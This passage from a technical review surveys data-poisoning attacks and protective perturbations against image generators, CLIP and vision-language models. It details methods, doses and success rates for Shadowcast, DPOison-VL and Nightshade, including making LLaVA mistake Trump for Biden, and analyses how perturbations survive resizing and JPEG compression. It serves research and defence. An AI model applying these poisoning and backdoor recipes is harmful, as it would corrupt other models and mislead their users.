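To explain the collapse, Ding and colleagues treat training as the alignment of two networks of points, one for captions and one for pictures. They propose a measure called alignment difficulty, the average over all training pairs of

α · D(x, y) + (1 − α) · S(x, y)

D is the distance between a picture x and its caption y in CLIP's shared space. S measures how much the distances between pictures differ from the distances between their captions. It is large if x lies close to pictures whose captions are far from y, or far from pictures whose captions are close to y. The team set α to 0.8, which gives most of the weight to D.

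Poisoning one concept barely changes the average, because its images make up so little of the data. The model can learn the wrong link as easily as it learned the right one. When many concepts are poisoned, the contradictions accumulate. The word "bird" is paired with images of birds and chandeliers, "chandelier" may be paired with images of chandeliers and hats, and neighbouring concepts have conflicting links too. Ding and colleagues argue that beyond some point the model can no longer represent all the links and instead learns a weighted average of them, which doesn't correspond to any meaningful picture.

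They prove that if different concepts are well separated, there is some choice of poison for which the difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They only conjecture that the model then implodes, and the theory gives no threshold at which it should. The measurements fit well within each type of poison but less well between types. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts gave a difficulty of 0.465 and an accuracy of 56.6%, while dirty-label poison in 100 concepts gave a slightly higher difficulty, 0.470, but a better accuracy, 65.4%. One likely reason is that the team computed the distances with CLIP, which may still place a perturbed image of a bird close to other bird images, while the generator trains on features closer to those of a chandelier.

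*Awakening the Hydra* (2026) examines the same problem for an attacker who wants to plant many backdoors without ruining the model. It traces the collapse to contradictory links between text and images and to overlap between the regions that different poisoned words control. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that an attacker with a specific goal has reason to poison fewer concepts or keep them apart. Artists who want to deter training have no such reason, and a hundred of them working independently could produce the same conflicting links.

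### Successors and tests on newer generators

*Nightshade* has few independent replications. Its closest follow-ups come from the same laboratory at the University of Chicago, and the main test on a newer type of generator uses a different attack.

Wu and colleagues alter pictures to mislead the model that a trainer uses to write captions. A poisoner who wants a generator to draw statues for "cat" starts with a picture of a statue and changes it by up to 16 grey levels per pixel, until its features in the captioning model resemble those of a cat picture. The captioning model then describes the statue as a cat, so the trainer's own software mislabels the picture even if the trainer discards every caption found on the web. In tests on three captioning models and two sets of pictures, between 71% and 93% of the altered pictures received the intended wrong caption.

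The team then kept only the pictures that had received the wrong caption and used them to fine-tune three generators. The most recent, FLUX, replaces the convolutional denoising network of earlier models with a transformer, the design also used for language models. Each fine-tuning set held 12,500 pairs, including 125 poisoned ones for each of 25 concepts. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% on SDXL and 99% on FLUX. Ordinary pictures with the same kind of wrong caption reached 85%, 93% and 100%, so the perturbation brought a large gain only on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Wu and colleagues suspect that perturbed pictures cause a higher loss and therefore larger changes to the parameters, and they measured such a difference on that model.

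A quarter of the data in these runs was poisoned, which makes the high success rates less surprising. The team ran a more informative test by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 image-text pairs. Of these, 2.5% were poisoned, with 500 poisoned images for each of 25 concepts, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. They ran this test only once because it took ten days on a single graphics card.

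These results show that a transformer-based generator can learn a wrong association from a modest number of pairs, but not that *Nightshade*'s own images would work on FLUX. The pictures in this attack actually show statues, so the attack doesn't depend on how FLUX's encoder represents a perturbation. A *Nightshade* image shows a dog, and if the perturbation fails to move it in the new encoder's feature space, the training set just gains another correctly captioned picture of a dog.

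Other groups have mostly pursued different goals. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons training pictures so that a generator adds a company's logo to its images even when the prompt contains no trigger word. *Customization under Fire* (2026) deals with poisoning plugins that people use to customise a generator.

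## Are models that pair images with text also affected?

A poisoned image generator has learned to link the word "dog" with the look of cats. Two other kinds of model use such links in the opposite direction, from pictures to words. Matching models such as CLIP score how well a caption fits a picture, and vision-language models answer questions about a picture. Researchers have poisoned both. Attacks on matching models mostly use false captions, while the clearest results with imperceptible changes come from attacks on vision-language models during fine-tuning.

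### One wrong pair in a batch of three

CLIP compares every picture in a batch with every caption. With sᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, multiplied by a scale factor, the loss for picture i in a batch of three is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + exp(sᵢ₃)) ]

The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the picture's own caption. Training also computes the loss in the other direction, for each caption against the three pictures, and averages all six losses.

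Suppose the first two pairs are correctly captioned "a dog on a beach" and "a red car". The third pair is poisoned and matches a photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a cat". A clean model might give this photograph scores of 4, 0 and 1 for the three captions, or probabilities of 93.6%, 1.7% and 4.7%. The loss is −log 0.047, or about 3.1. Its gradient is 0.936 for the first score, 0.017 for the second and −0.953 for the third. The next training step therefore moves the photograph towards the cat caption and, almost as strongly, away from the dog caption.

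Training can also lower this loss by moving the caption, that is, by changing the text encoder's output for "a photo of a cat". Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that this makes matching models harder to poison than classifiers, whose labels can't move. They therefore pair the same picture with many different captions that mention the chosen label, so that moving the one picture is easier than moving all the captions.

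### Attacks through captions

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on the 3 million image-caption pairs in Conceptual Captions. In their attack, the poisoner adds the target image itself to the training set with false captions, whereas feature collision leaves the target out. With three such pairs, the target received the poisoner's chosen label, out of 1,000 possible labels, in 40% of trials. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million from another web collection, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

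Adding a visible patch of 16 by 16 pixels to 300 pictures also planted a backdoor, which worked about half the time. The backdoor was about equally strong in training sets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs, each containing the 300 poisoned pictures. Larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) attacked text-based image search in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They fine-tuned an already trained CLIP model on a dataset in which 125 pairs (0.08%) matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards, an aeroplane appeared among the first five results for 86% of new sheep captions, compared with 9% of randomly chosen captions. On a larger dataset, they used 1,420 false pairs (0.24%) to link boats with dogs. A dog then appeared among the first ten results for 52% of boat captions, against a baseline of 12%.

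Both studies use dirty-label poison, so caption filters and recaptioning could remove much of it. Carlini and Terzis mention adding faint random noise to the pictures, but only to stop software from recognising repeated copies as identical. The model learns nothing from that noise, and the copy detectors that some trainers now use would probably still recognise the copies.

*CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence, also tests an attack that leaves accurate captions unchanged. The poisoner adds a patch to 1,500 pictures whose captions already mention bananas, so that the model learns to connect the patch with the word. However, the patch is a backdoor trigger, not an imperceptible change to the image.

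### Imperceptible noise in CLIP's training data

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, used imperceptible changes to try to make whole collections of captioned photographs useless for training CLIP models from scratch. The simplest version adds noise of up to 8 grey levels, which gives the model a shortcut for matching pictures with captions. The poisoner alternates between training a surrogate model and adjusting the noise to lower the surrogate's loss.

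Its effect depended heavily on the dataset. On MS-COCO, which has about 83,000 training pictures, a clean model ranked a correct caption in its top ten for 65.1% of test pictures, while a model trained on the altered pictures did so for only 1.7%. On Flickr8k, which has 6,000 training pictures, the figure fell only from 22.7% to 13.8%. Liu and colleagues think the captions in a small dataset differ too much for the model to learn one shortcut that covers them all.

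They therefore also added a few optimised words to the start of each caption, which brought the Flickr8k figure down to about 4%. The words are easy to notice. For example, one caption about a man and two dogs in the snow began with "Conde matsu grinding". Using more natural words gave weaker protection.

These tests altered every pair in the training set, so they don't show that a few perturbed pictures can change what CLIP learns from a web scrape.

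Protection was also unreliable when the trainer started from an already trained model. Liu and colleagues gave celebrities new names and fine-tuned CLIP to recognise them. They computed the protective noise and added words on a ResNet-50 image encoder. This protection reduced the share of successful searches from 85.3% to 6% on a larger ResNet, but only from 94% to 93.3% on a vision transformer, which has a different design. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), image noise alone lowered the accuracy of a partly fine-tuned CLIP model by only 4% to 6%.

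According to *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026), large vision-language models may resist such noise even better because they have more capacity and more thorough training. But attacks designed to produce a specific wrong answer have still worked on them.

### Making one politician look like another

A vision-language model typically has a vision encoder that turns the picture into features, a connector that converts these into a form that a language model can process, and a language model that generates the answer. To teach the model to follow instructions, developers fine-tune it on pictures paired with questions and answers or with detailed descriptions. They often freeze the vision encoder at this stage. This helps a poisoner, as frozen layers do in feature collision, because training doesn't change the features that the encoder produces from a poisoned image.

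Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, used this to make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. The poisoner starts with a photograph of Biden, x_d, and a photograph of Trump, x_o, and looks for the altered picture x that minimises

‖F(x) − F(x_o)‖ subject to ‖x − x_d‖∞ ≤ 8

Here F is the vision encoder, and no pixel value may change by more than 8 grey levels. The altered image still looks like Biden, and its text describes Biden, but its features resemble those of a Trump image. Training on such pairs teaches the language model to write "Joe Biden" when it receives features of a Trump image. *Nightshade* builds its pairs the same way. A vision-language model that learned the same wrong link would call a cat a dog.

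The text has to stress the chosen concept without contradicting the picture. An existing vision-language model describes the unaltered photograph, and a language model then rewrites the description to mention Biden by name. Each picture takes 2,000 optimisation steps, or about a minute and a half on one graphics card.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 3,500 detailed picture descriptions plus poisoned pairs meant to make it identify Trump as Biden. With 30 poisoned pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on photographs that the poisoner hadn't used. With 50, or 1.4% of the clean set, it succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a second task, the model called a car's check-engine light a low-fuel warning more than 80% of the time. Scores on two general tests of visual question answering hardly changed,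 so a trainer who relied on them wouldn't notice the attack.

Because these models write sentences, a poisoner can also change how they describe something without changing what they call it. In two further tasks, the poisoned model described junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. Human raters found its answers coherent and mostly relevant to the picture. The video-game result is less impressive because the clean model already praised the games' physical benefits for about half the test pictures.

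In these experiments, the poisoner has the vision encoder of the model under attack. This is often realistic because developers reuse public encoders. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this reuse among the reasons poisoning is a greater risk for these models. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the attack transfers between models by computing the perturbations on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA's. The attack was weaker but generally still worked. Adding more poisoned pairs made it stronger, except in the junk food task with MiniGPT-v2 as the surrogate, where extra poison didn't reliably help. The attack still worked in three of the four tasks when the whole training set was JPEG-compressed.

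### Newer models and preference training

After instruction tuning, many developers train a model on preferences. Each example contains an image, a question and two answers, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Jian and Yang (*DPOison-VL*, 2026) poisoned this stage in recent models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families.

A poisoned example might show Biden and ask who he is, with "Joe Biden" as the preferred answer and "Donald Trump" as the rejected one. A person checking the example would find no errors. The perturbation, again at most 8 grey levels per pixel, is made by gradient matching, which adjusts the picture until the example's gradient points in the direction that would make the model call clean pictures of Trump "Biden". The software then ranks the finished examples by how far each should shift the model's answers and keeps the highest-ranked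 ones.

The clean training set held 12,283 preference pairs, so a 2% dose is about 250 poisoned pairs. On the smallest Qwen model, Jian and Yang compared their method with random noise, feature collision and ordinary pictures whose preferred and rejected answers they had swapped.

| Poison | Trump named as Biden (2% dose) | Red car called blue (5% dose) | Red traffic light called green (2% dose) |
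|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, correct answers | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Feature collision, correct answers | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Gradient matching, correct answers | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98% |
| Unaltered pictures, swapped answers | 83.8% | 64% | 98.5% |

The optimised pictures worked about as well as openly false answers, so hiding the poison barely weakened the attack in this setting. Feature collision, the principle behind Shadowcast, mostly failed, even on the same pair of politicians. Jian and Yang suggest that preferences between whole answers involve finer distinctions than class labels do. Both the models and the training method differ from those in the Shadowcast experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the different result.

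In the main tests, the poisoner has the exact model that the trainer starts from, which is possible only with open models. The changes to the pictures may also be easier to see than the pixel limit suggests. The pictures' average LPIPS distances from the originals were between 0.15 and 0.24, well above *Nightshade*'s budget of 0.07 and close to the level at which artists in the *Glaze* survey could easily see the changes.

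### Protecting private photographs

Moving a picture in feature space can also protect someone's privacy. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider someone who collects another person's photographs from social media, writes descriptions that include that person's name, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. Anyone who later shows the model a new photograph of that person can learn the name. With suitable training descriptions, the model can also reveal who owns a car or a pet in the picture, or which people are partners, relatives or colleagues.

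DP²-VL breaks the link between the face and this information. It doesn't make the person look like anyone else to the model. Instead, it moves each photograph's features, measured after the connector, towards the opposite of their original direction. With c for the cosine similarity between the altered and the original features, the software essentially minimises

exp(10c) − log((1 − c)/2 + ξ)

where ξ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. While the two sets of features still point in broadly the same direction, the first term pushes them apart very strongly. Its effect fades once c falls below zero, and the second term then keeps pushing towards −1, the exact opposite. The limit is 8 grey levels per pixel. During the optimisation, the software also blurs, resizes, crops, partly covers or adds noise to the picture at random, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact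 version of the file.

A model fine-tuned on these photographs learns to connect the person's name with a region of feature space that doesn't contain ordinary photographs of that person, so it usually fails to produce the name when given a new, unaltered photograph.

Miao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 with seven kinds of photograph, including portraits and pictures of couples or colleagues. Each kind covered ten people with about 25 pictures each, some for training and the rest for testing. When given general requests to describe the portraits, models trained on unprotected pictures revealed the person's identity in 94% of tests. With every training picture protected, the rate fell to 2.1%. Protection was less effective against direct questions about personal details, for which the rate fell from 95.2% to 7.2%.

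The protection depends on altering nearly all the pictures. In tests with general requests, the model still revealed the identity 50.7% of the time when 80% of the pictures were protected, and 83.6% of the time when 40% were. The model evidently learns the link well enough from the remaining clean photographs. Someone who starts protecting new uploads, but has old pictures online or appears in friends' albums, would get much less protection than the 2.1% figure suggests.

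A trainer can also try to remove the perturbation by processing the pictures before fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues tried JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. The table gives the share of tests on portraits in which the model revealed the identity.

| Training pictures | General requests | Direct questions |
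|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94% | 95.2% |
| Protected | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Protected, then DiffPure with 100 steps | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| Protected, then DiffPure with 250 steps | 22.3% | 26.8% |

Both treatments weaken the protection, but the model still reveals far less than one trained on unprotected pictures. More purification didn't help the trainer. Miao and colleagues suspect that 250 steps remove the perturbation but also distort the faces. Results also varied with the kind of photograph. After 100 steps of DiffPure, general requests revealed identities in 32.4% of tests on pictures of people with their belongings, but only 5.2% on family pictures.

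Blur did more damage than either treatment. With general requests, a strong blur raised the rate for portraits to 32.4%, while resizing left it at 3.3%. Part of the increase may not reflect real recognition, because after heavy blurring the model tended to repeat what it had memorised, whatever picture it was given.

The method also worked on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, where the rates for portraits with general requests were 3.1% and 5.2%, respectively. But Miao and colleagues computed new perturbations for each model, so these results don't show whether a perturbation made for one model works on another. This matters because a person who posts a photograph can't know which model a stranger will fine-tune and can upload only one version of the file.

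### Pretraining remains mostly untested

Shadowcast, DPOison-VL and DP²-VL all poison the fine-tuning of a vision-language model that has already been trained. None of them tests whether perturbed pictures would have the same effect during pretraining, when the model learns from a much larger collection. This matters to people who post pictures on the web, because scraped pictures often enter during pretraining. A trainer may also update the vision encoder at that stage, which could let the model learn to separate the altered pictures of Biden from pictures of Trump, as happened with the altered frog that Shafahi and colleagues tested.

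More work covers the pretraining of matching models, but most of it uses other kinds of poison. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) attacks CLIP's pretraining with plausible but misleading captions. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence for the same stage against attackers who supply false captions, with or without a trigger in the picture. The noise that Liu and colleagues tested is closest to imperceptible poisoning, but they applied it to the whole of a small training set.

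One reason for the gap is the computing time required. Training a single CLIP model on Conceptual Captions takes roughly 100 hours on a graphics card, according to both Carlini and Terzis and *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). Measuring a success rate reliably requires training many models. Even Conceptual Captions is less than a hundredth the size of the dataset used for the original CLIP.

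Researchers have poisoned pretraining at a larger scale in models that handle only text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poison in those documents was plain text, whereas a perturbed photograph also has to produce the right features in an encoder that may not exist yet when the poisoner posts it.

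## Do the changes survive resizing and compression?

A poisoner computes a perturbation for one exact set of pixel values, but the trainer's network almost never receives those values. The website hosting the image may compress it again, and the trainer's software usually shrinks and crops it. A person would still recognize the image, but each step can change pixel values by as much as the perturbation did. How much of the perturbation survives depends mostly on how fine its patterns are.

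### Fine and coarse patterns

Any picture is the sum of many striped patterns, each with its own width, direction and strength. Broad stripes form gradual changes, such as a darkening sky, and narrower ones form outlines and fur. The finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. A perturbation is a sum of the same patterns, and its energy (the average squared change per pixel) is divided among them.

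Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so most of a photograph's energy lies in coarse patterns. But a common way to make perturbations is to move every pixel up or down by the same small step, depending on the sign of its gradient. Guo, Lin and colleagues point out in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026) that the result is close to white noise, whose energy is spread evenly over all patterns, fine and coarse.

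### What shrinking removes

Software typically shrinks a picture by a factor of s per side by averaging nearby pixels and keeping one value for each s-by-s block. The smaller picture can hold only patterns that repeat at most once every 2s original pixels, which is the lowest 1/s of the original frequency range in each direction. A noise-like perturbation therefore keeps about 1/s² of its energy.

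Shrinking a photo from 12 megapixels to 1 divides each side by √12, or about 3.5, so each new pixel averages about 12 old ones. If the perturbation randomly added or subtracted 4 grey levels at each pixel, those changes mostly cancel out, leaving a typical change of 4/√12, or about 1.2 levels. The perturbation keeps about a twelfth of its energy per pixel. The dog remains visible because the pixels averaged together in its dark ear were all dark already.

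The table applies this rule to a 12-megapixel photograph at the four sizes the Qwen team uses for training.

| Size after shrinking | Energy kept | Typical change left from 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 35% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 9% | 1.2 |
| 512 × 512 | 2% | 0.6 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.5% | 0.3 |

Images uploaded at lower resolution lose less of the perturbation when a trainer shrinks them. An illustration posted at 1.5 megapixels, for example, keeps about two thirds of the perturbation's energy at 1 megapixel.

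Some software resizes images without averaging their pixels. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, notes that the resizing algorithms in computer vision systems typically use only a small number of specific pixels from the original. The noise in those pixels keeps its full strength, but they no longer form the combination that the poisoner optimised. An attacker can also hide an entirely different picture in the pixels that the algorithm will keep. Lohn describes the defences as trivial for anyone who knows about the threat.

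Cropping leaves the remaining pixel values unchanged, so it doesn't remove fine patterns. But it cuts off part of the perturbation and shifts the rest, which can weaken the attack. Gradient matching, for example, lost most of its effect against random shifts and crops until the poisoner included them in the optimisation.

### What JPEG compression rounds away

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for finer patterns, which people notice less, and at lower quality settings. Many programs also store colour at half the resolution of brightness, which removes fine patterns in the colours.

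At quality 75, the standard table for brightness sets a rounding step of 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest. A noise-like perturbation of 4 grey levels adds or subtracts about 4 from each of the 64 weights. In an ordinary photograph, the weight of the finest pattern is usually close to zero, so a change of 4 disappears when the software rounds to the nearest multiple of 50. If the poisoner instead raises all 64 pixels in the block by 4 grey levels, the weight of the flat pattern rises by 32, or four steps, and the change survives.

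Websites choose their own compression and resizing settings. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) cites earlier findings that nine out of ten social media platforms use JPEG compression. Facebook's JPEG quality settings ranged from 71 to 92, and it also shrank images larger than 2,048 pixels. One study put Instagram's quality at 50, but Nasyrov and colleagues' test uploads suggested about 80.

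### Losses measured on photo editors

Guo and colleagues measured the effects of resizing in the most detail, but they studied photo editing, not the poisoning of training data. In their setting, the owner of a photograph adds a perturbation before posting it. The perturbation is meant to spoil the edit if someone later gives the photograph to an AI editor with an instruction such as "Make it snowy winter". The editor is already trained and does not learn from the photograph.

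The team measures the effect by editing the protected photograph and the original with the same instruction and random seed, then computing the LPIPS distance between the two results. A larger distance means the perturbation disrupted the edit more.

On 2-megapixel photographs, a perturbation computed at full size had an effect of 0.157 when the editor received the photograph at full size, 0.077 when each side was reduced to a half, and 0.044 when each side was reduced to a third. Shrinking each side by a factor of s also divides the typical pixel change by s. If the effect were proportional to that change, it would be 0.079 at a factor of 2 and 0.052 at a factor of 3. This prediction is close to the measured effect at 2 but slightly underestimates the loss at 3.

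The perturbation was also inefficient before any shrinking. In tests on eight photographs, the coarsest noise changed the edits most and the finest changed them little. The encoder's latent changed most in response to patterns that repeat about every 10 pixels. In a 12-megapixel original that will be shrunk to 1 megapixel, those patterns repeat about every 35 pixels, and noise-like perturbations have little of their energy at that scale.

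If the owner knew the editor's working size, the perturbation could survive resizing intact. The owner could compute it on a copy of that size, then enlarge it by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels. Shrinking by plain averaging would turn each block back into the original pixel. But editors reduce photographs to anything from about 0.25 to 4 megapixels, and the owner doesn't know which editor someone will use. A perturbation computed at 1 megapixel works within a limited range of sizes. At much smaller sizes, its patterns vanish or become too fine for the editor to respond to.

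In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested compression and resizing together on 100 portraits. The protections DF-RAP and FaceLock are meant to disrupt photo edits, while Mist and Silencer-I were tested against software that turns a portrait into a talking video. The researchers compared the outputs from protected and unprotected portraits using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A higher SSIM therefore means weaker protection.

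| Protection | No processing | JPEG at quality 75 | Half size | JPEG, then half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.853 | 0.881 |
| FaceLock | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| Mist | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.628 | 0.649 |
| Silencer-I | 0.469 | 0.605 | 0.670 | 0.697 |

DF-RAP was designed specifically for the compression that social networks use, yet it lost most of its effect when the portraits were halved in size. FaceLock kept most of its effect throughout. In these results, resizing alone causes most of the loss and adding compression makes little difference, although Sun and colleagues emphasise the danger of several steps in sequence.

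### Averaging over transformations

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation. The poisoner lists the changes that an image may undergo and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

the average over t of D(t(x + δ))

where t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a resize or crop, and D is the effect the poisoner wants. In each round, the software draws a transformation, applies it to the altered image, computes the effect, and traces the gradient back through the transformation to the original pixels. A change that helps at one size and hurts at another tends to cancel out over many rounds, while a change that helps at most sizes accumulates. Gradient matching and DP²-VL both use this principle.

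The rounding step in JPEG compression gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded weights unchanged. Software therefore replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

Optimising a perturbation to survive image processing protects it only against the processing that the poisoner anticipated. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested perturbations of up to 8 grey levels that were meant to make an already trained vision-language model misread text in photographs. They optimised one type of perturbation for JPEG qualities between 60 and 95 and combined it with several others. The attack weakened as quality fell further below that range, with the model's accuracy rising from 60% at quality 30 to 67% at 20 and 77% at 10. When the team added perturbations optimised for qualities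 down to 10, accuracy at quality 20 fell from 71% to 59% with a smooth version of JPEG.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether rounding explains why compression helps. They predicted what share of the JPEG weights would round back to their values in the clean image, and compared this share with the model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.19 for text in photographs and 0.26 for pictures of products, so the predicted share accounts for only a small part of the differences in accuracy between images.

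### Optimising for the weakest size

Expectation over transformation optimises a perturbation's average effect, so the result can still fail at some sizes. Suppose one perturbation has effects of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 on small, medium and large copies of a photograph, and another has an effect of 0.38 on each. The method selects the first because its average is 0.40, even though it does little at the small size. Patterns of medium width are useful at many sizes, while those that work best at the smallest or largest size help at few others, so optimising the average leaves the perturbation weaker at both ends of the range.

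Guo and colleagues' method, SRIM, looks for the perturbation that maximises the smallest effect over all sizes:

max over δ of [ min over s of Dₛ(δ) ], with no pixel changed by more than the budget

Here Dₛ is the distance between the latents of the altered and original photographs after both have been shrunk by s, divided by the length of the original's latent. Checking every size in every round would be slow, so the software uses a small set of sizes, six for a 12-megapixel photograph, spaced by equal ratios. It keeps a running average, r, of the effect at each size and draws the next size at random, with a probability proportional to exp(−r/0.1). A size with a running average of 1.2 is therefore about 20 times more likely to be chosen than one with 1.5. The software then adjusts the pixels to increase the effect at the chosen size. A photograph takes 200 rounds, or about three minutes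 on one graphics card.

The team also derived a limit on how strong any perturbation's effect can be at the image size where it works least well. In their simplified model, the limit on the squared effect, relative to that of a perturbation made for a single known size, is proportional to 1/ln S, where S is the largest shrinking factor divided by the smallest. Raising S from 4 to 16 only halves this limit. By contrast, shrinking each side of the image by another factor of 4 reduces the squared effect of a noise-like perturbation to a sixteenth.

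The main test used a budget of 4 grey levels on 160 photographs with a median size of 11.3 megapixels. The table shows the effect on FLUX.2-klein 4B, a recent open editor, at different shrinking factors. PCA and Mist are earlier protections. "Latent distance" means the software maximises Dₛ, as SRIM does.

| Objective and sizes used | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, 1 megapixel only | 0.189 | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
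| Mist, average over sizes | 0.323 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 0.192 |
| Latent distance, 1 megapixel only | 0.211 | 0.185 | 0.148 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Latent distance, average over sizes | 0.473 | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.382 |
| Latent distance, weakest size (SRIM) | 0.463 | 0.487 | 0.514 | 0.515 | 0.466 |

SRIM's weakest result is 2.4 times Mist's, mostly because SRIM uses a different objective. With the same objective, averaging does about as well as SRIM until the resizing factor reaches 8. For a typical test photograph, that factor is just outside the range that either method covers.

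Choosing the weakest size also seems to matter less than covering the range evenly. In a smaller test on 40 photographs, the lowest effect was 0.398 with SRIM, 0.406 when the software chose among the same sizes almost at random, and 0.360 with ordinary averaging. A poisoner could probably get most of the benefit by including the smallest and largest likely sizes as often as those in between.

JPEG compression still weakens the effect. After compression at quality 75, SRIM's lowest effect fell from 0.398 to 0.150, and Mist's fell from 0.166 to 0.101. The team compressed the photographs after shrinking them, whereas a website usually compresses a picture before a trainer shrinks it. Compressing first should weaken SRIM less, because a pattern coarse enough to survive shrinking spans several JPEG blocks in the large file and is almost flat within each one.

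### The cost in visibility

Coarser patterns survive shrinking, but people can also see them more easily. A web browser shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to fit the screen, which averages away noise-like changes before anyone sees them. Changes that survive when the trainer's software resizes the image tend to survive the browser's resizing too.

Guo and colleagues shrank the protected and original photographs to 1 megapixel and compared them using LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look to people. With the latent-distance objective and the same budget of 4 grey levels, the distance was 0.111 for the perturbation computed only at 1 megapixel and 0.207 for SRIM. Pixel-based measures at full size gave similar scores for both. SRIM's LPIPS distance is about three times *Nightshade*'s budget.

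SRIM still gives more protection for the same visibility. At an LPIPS distance of 0.10, its lowest effect was 0.341, compared with 0.159 for the best earlier method. With a budget of 2 grey levels, it reached 0.336, while the earlier methods reached at most 0.246 with a budget of 8. A poisoner can therefore make the changes more durable by choosing patterns more carefully, but at a fixed budget, coarser patterns are also easier to see.

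Lin and colleagues tested a more extreme case on shopping pages, using visible perturbations of up to 64 grey levels that they had optimised to survive web processing. The perturbations made a model choose the wrong product in 37 of 60 trials, and in 31 of 60 after the pictures were halved in size, compressed and enlarged again.

### What applies to poisoned training images

Photo protection and poisons such as *Nightshade* both work by changing what an image encoder produces. The 1/s² rule applies to both because it describes changes to the pixels before they reach the encoder. The greater response to coarser patterns should also carry over to generators that train on latents, at least those with similar encoders. Guo and colleagues report how far the latent moved for one photograph. At the size where it had the least effect, SRIM's perturbation moved the latent by 1.54 times the original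 latent's length, compared with 1.37 for averaging and 0.44 for a perturbation computed at 1 megapixel.

Direction matters more to a poisoner than to someone who only wants to spoil an edit. SRIM spoils edits by pushing an image's latent as far as possible in any direction, whereas *Nightshade* has to move a dog's latent towards that of a particular picture of a cat. Mist and PhotoGuard have objectives closer to *Nightshade*'s because they also aim at a chosen latent, and both had much weaker effects than SRIM even when the software averaged over sizes. A poisoner who copied SRIM's objective might teach a generator to draw damaged dogs, but would have no reason to expect it to draw cats instead.

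We also can't predict an attack success rate from the figures for disrupted edits, because an edit uses one photograph once, while training combines small effects from many images. Even a weak shift could affect the trained model if it pointed the same way in hundreds of pictures.

Many trainers also use the same picture at several sizes. A perturbation that survives only at 1,024 pixels would have little effect during an earlier training stage at 256 pixels but might still work later. Failure at one size therefore matters less to a poisoner than to someone protecting a photograph against a single edit, as long as training includes a size at which the poison works. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this, because neither team trained a model on the altered images.

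### Tests on Glaze and Nightshade

Tools designed to interfere with training provide more direct evidence. *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), a dissertation by *Nightshade*'s lead developer, includes results for Fawkes, which alters photographs of a person so that a face-recognition system trained on them won't recognise that person in unaltered photographs. Stronger JPEG compression reduced the protection, but it also reduced the system's accuracy on normal images. Blurring and added noise also reduced accuracy, but the protection remained high.

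Shan reports that *Glaze*'s protection stayed high when someone compressed the artworks before training a model to imitate the artist. The *Glaze* team at the University of Chicago also says that cropping, resizing, compression, smoothing, added noise and screenshots do not break the tool.

Nasyrov and colleagues tested that claim independently by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on works by Van Gogh, Dürer, Rousseau and Mucha. For each artist, they trained one model on 20 original images, one on versions protected with *Glaze* 2.1 at its highest intensity, and three on protected versions processed in different ways. Ninety people, not chosen for their knowledge of art, then looked at 15 generated images per artist and selected those that best represented the artist's style.

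| Training images | Share of generated images selected |
|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% |
| Protected with *Glaze* | 26.5% |
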